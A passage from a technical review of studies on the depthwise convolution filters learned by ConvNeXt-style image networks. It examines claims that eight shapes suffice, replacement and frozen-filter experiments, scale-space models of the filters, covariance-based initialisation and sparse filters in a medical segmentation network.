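The random slices are a weak control, however. If their weights were independent, the best of eight would capture only about 7% of a typical slice's variation around its mean, so the network would have received almost none of its original shapes. The ten evenly spaced candidates also failed, leaving the Huge network at 2.0%, even though they came from an autoencoder trained on real slices. A fairer comparison would use other sets of eight designed to approximate the same slices, such as the centres of eight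 clusters. It would show whether these particular shapes are necessary or other sets would work too.

### The added constant

Babaiee and colleagues chose transformations of the form af + b because they preserve a slice's appearance as a heatmap. They don't preserve what the slice computes. Adding b to all 49 weights gives:

(af + b) * X = a · (f * X) + 49b · (mean of X in the 7×7 window)

The second term is a local average, which varies across the image. If f sums to zero and b is 0.04, the added term is 0.39 in a uniform region where the channel is 0.2, and 1.57 in one where the channel is 0.8. Without b, the slice would give 0 in both regions.

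*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* argues that bias terms can compensate for the base level of a slice. A bias adds the same number everywhere, so this works only if the local average is the same at every position. Otherwise the pointwise layer would need another channel to carry the missing average.

The replacement experiment thus uses nine patterns: the eight slices and a uniform 7×7 box. It also fits two numbers to each slice. For the Huge network, this makes 99,264 numbers, about 4% of the original 2.4 million weights. Because b equals the mean of the old slice, every replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on a uniform region. The networks with eight random slices also kept these constants but still scored near chance, so the local averages alone are not enough to preserve accuracy.

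The constant b also affects which names fit the shapes. The eighth slice looks like a Gaussian blob, but its weights sum to zero, while a blur's weights sum to 1. As stored, the slice subtracts a broad surround from the centre, and it acts as a blur only with a suitable positive b.

### What the eight slices look like

Babaiee and colleagues compare four of the slices with difference operators, two with first derivatives of Gaussians, and the last two with a difference of Gaussians and a Gaussian. The printed weights suggest a simpler description for most of them. All eight have length 1, so the square of a weight is its share of the total:

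| Slice | Largest weight | Position | Share of the squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | one below the centre | 88% |
| 2 | 0.85 | one right of the centre | 72% |
| 3 | 0.88 | one above the centre | 77% |
| 4 | 0.87 | one left of the centre | 76% |
| 5 | 0.54 | one left of the centre | 29% |
| 6 | 0.68 | one below the centre | 46% |
| 7 | 0.98 | centre | 96% |
| 8 | 0.92 | centre | 85% |

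Slices 5 and 6 are broad edges, one horizontal and one vertical. The other six mostly copy the channel from a single position, either the centre or one of its four neighbours. Slices 7 and 8 are very similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Slices 1 to 4 aren't pure copies. Slice 2 has a centre weight of −0.46 and a main weight of 0.85, so it can reasonably be called a difference. Slice 1 is less clearly a difference, because its centre weight is only −0.23 against a main weight of 0.94.

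This may help explain why Zheng and colleagues could replace learned slices with frozen ones that have one nonzero weight. If trained slices mostly copy neighbouring positions, single-weight slices can do the same, and the pointwise layers can subtract one copy from another.

### Idealised versions of the eight

For *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Tony Lindeberg, working with Babaiee and Kiasari, replaced the eight slices with formulas from scale-space theory. This branch of image processing starts from general requirements, such as treating all directions alike, and derives which filters satisfy them. The answer is Gaussians and their derivatives. On a pixel grid, the one-dimensional Gaussian becomes:

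T(n; σ) = e^(−σ²) · I_n(σ²)

Here n is the distance from the centre in pixels, σ sets the width, and I_n is a modified Bessel function. Multiplying a horizontal and a vertical version gives a two-dimensional blob. The study models slice 8 as this blob, slices 1 to 6 as differences between shifted copies of it, and slice 7 as a sharpening filter.

The fitted widths are small. For slice 8, σ is about 0.6, which gives a weight of about 0.52 at the centre and 0.09 at each of the four nearest positions. A blob this narrow blurs only slightly, as the largest weights in the table suggest.

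The researchers tried six ways of fitting the widths and, as before, replaced every slice in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with its closest match. Without retraining, accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 65.7%, compared with 76.7% for the eight extracted slices and 83.0% for the original network. The formulas capture the general shape of the slices, but even the best fit was about 11 points less accurate than the extracted slices.

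Most of this difference disappears after training. With the idealised slices frozen and the other weights trained, accuracy averaged 82.5% over three runs, against 82.7% for the extracted eight and 82.8% for normal training. Allowing the widths to change gave 82.6%. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* infers that the type of shape matters more than its exact width. The pointwise layers may instead have compensated for the differences, and these runs can't distinguish the two explanations.

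Two features of the setup gave the frozen networks a head start. The researchers chose each channel's type by classifying the matching slice of a fully trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. They also took all the other starting weights from a network pre-trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, so those weights had developed alongside learned slices.

That layout uses the eight slices very unevenly. Slice 8 was the closest match for 4,176 of the 6,624 slices (63%) and slice 7 for another 915 (14%), while slice 5 was the closest match for only 154. A match can be poor, since every slice has to be assigned to one of the eight. Researchers could test how much the layout contributes by assigning the same numbers of each type to random channels and training again.

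The set contains only horizontal and vertical edges. In principle, these are enough for any direction φ, because:

∂_φ = cos φ · ∂_x + sin φ · ∂_y

But both derivatives must come from the same feature, and a depthwise layer applies only one slice to each channel. To find a feature's diagonal edges this way, the network needs that feature in two channels, one with a horizontal edge slice and the other with a vertical one. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* likewise states that its account of combined shapes applies to the population of slices, not to individual slices.

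### Training with only eight shapes

The 2025 study by Babaiee and colleagues had already trained networks whose depthwise slices stayed fixed to the extracted eight, apart from a learned "bias":

| Network | Normal training | Normal training after pre-training | Eight frozen slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 79.7% | 80.3% | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 82.5% | 82.9% | 82.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Base | 84.3% | 84.9% | 84.6% |
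| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 84.5% | 85.8% | 85.4% |
| HorNet Tiny | 82.3% | not reported | 81.8% |

For every ConvNeXt V2 model, the frozen version falls between the two baselines. Whether freezing helped or hurt therefore depends on how the frozen networks were initialised. Babaiee and colleagues describe the runs as training from scratch, but *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* uses the same phrase for networks that began with pre-trained weights. The 2025 study also doesn't explain how it assigned the eight slices to channels and reports no error bars.

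The word "bias" is ambiguous too. Babaiee and colleagues derive it from the constant b, which would make it a learned amount of local averaging. If it is an ordinary bias instead, the slices always sum to zero and no depthwise layer can output a local average. Babaiee and colleagues also drop the factor a because the next pointwise layer can absorb it. In ConvNeXt, that layer can't absorb it exactly, because a normalisation step between the two layers uses the mean and spread of all channels at each position, so rescaling one channel affects the others. This matters little for networks trained with the fixed slices from the start.

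The main omission is a run that freezes random slices and trains the rest of the network. The 0.1% result for eight random slices comes from replacing slices in a finished network, so it doesn't show how well a network would do if its other weights were trained with those slices in place. The nearest evidence comes from other architectures. Cazenavette and colleagues report that ConvMixers with frozen random slices perform only slightly worse than fully trained ones on ImageNet at every depth they tested, while Gavrikov and Keuper found ImageNet losses of 3.2 to 8.2 points in networks with pointwise layers after their spatial ones. Random slices would therefore probably achieve part of the eight slices' success.

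Still, success with only eight shapes is more informative than success with a different random slice on every channel. As before, rebuilding arbitrary 7×7 slices takes 49 linearly independent ones, although *Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers* notes that they may repeat across channels. Thousands of random slices easily include 49 independent ones. The eight shapes, even with the uniform box, span at most nine of the 49 dimensions, so a single layer can't rebuild arbitrary slices from them. The network's accuracy with these shapes suggests that ConvNeXt doesn't need the other 40 dimensions within one layer, perhaps because successive layers can combine small shifts into larger patterns. Running the same experiment with eight random slices shared by all layers would show whether it matters which dimensions the slices span.

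The advantage on small datasets is larger but just as hard to interpret. On Pets, ConvNeXt Femto reached 66.4% with the eight slices, compared with 56.0% with frozen ImageNet slices and 36.3% with normal training. On Flowers, the figures were 77.7%, 73.2% and 66.0%. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the eight slices did slightly worse than normal training, at 96.3% against 96.9%. This pattern would be expected if fixing the slices mainly prevents overfitting. The eight slices probably help with that, but other simple slices might work just as well.

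### Fewer constraints and fewer weights

In *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, Trockman, Willmott and Kolter describe slices by their covariance matrix instead of sorting them into types. For 7×7 slices, this matrix is 49×49. Its diagonal gives the variance of the weight at each position, and its other entries show how the weights at two positions vary together. They found clear repeating structure in these matrices across architectures, datasets and the sizes of the patches into which a network first divides its images.

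They then built similar matrices from a formula, with a different width for each depth, and drew random starting slices from them. This worked much better than earlier ways of initialising slices, including drawing them from the covariance of a trained network. In the earlier frozen experiment, random slices with a suitable covariance also recovered most of the gap to learned ones. Slices drawn this way don't fall into eight types. Much of the benefit of trained shapes therefore seems to come from a few statistical properties, mainly that weights are concentrated at the centre and vary smoothly, rather than from eight exact patterns.

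A medical-imaging study from 2026 asked how many weights a depthwise slice needs at all. Alkhadrawi and Mahmoud (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient 3D Segmentation of Liver and Liver tumors*, trained a U-Net to outline livers and tumours in CT scans. The scans are three-dimensional, so each slice becomes a 3×3×3 block of 27 weights. The researchers gave every weight a gate z that could close during training and added a charge for each gate likely to stay open:

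L = L_seg + λ · Σ P(z ≠ 0)

L_seg measures errors in the outlines, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At least one weight per block stays open, because closing all of them would remove the channel. A block with one open weight performs a shift.

Blocks in the deep decoder, which begins to rebuild a full-size outline from the network's smallest maps, kept fewer than two open weights on average. Blocks in the encoder, which processes the scan first, kept more than five. The encoder blocks also kept more in repeated runs, and the difference became clearer as λ increased. Because this training penalised extra weights, the results don't show what ordinary training produces, but they indicate that the need for spatial detail varies with depth.

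Alkhadrawi and Mahmoud also replaced blocks with fixed shifts. On a two-dimensional endoscopy task, they froze between 29% and 84% of the slices in five arrangements and trained each arrangement five times. They found no significant difference between the arrangements, but all five did better than a network with every slice frozen. They didn't compare arrangements in three dimensions, where the deepest maps are much smaller, and they don't assume that the choice of layers would matter as little there.
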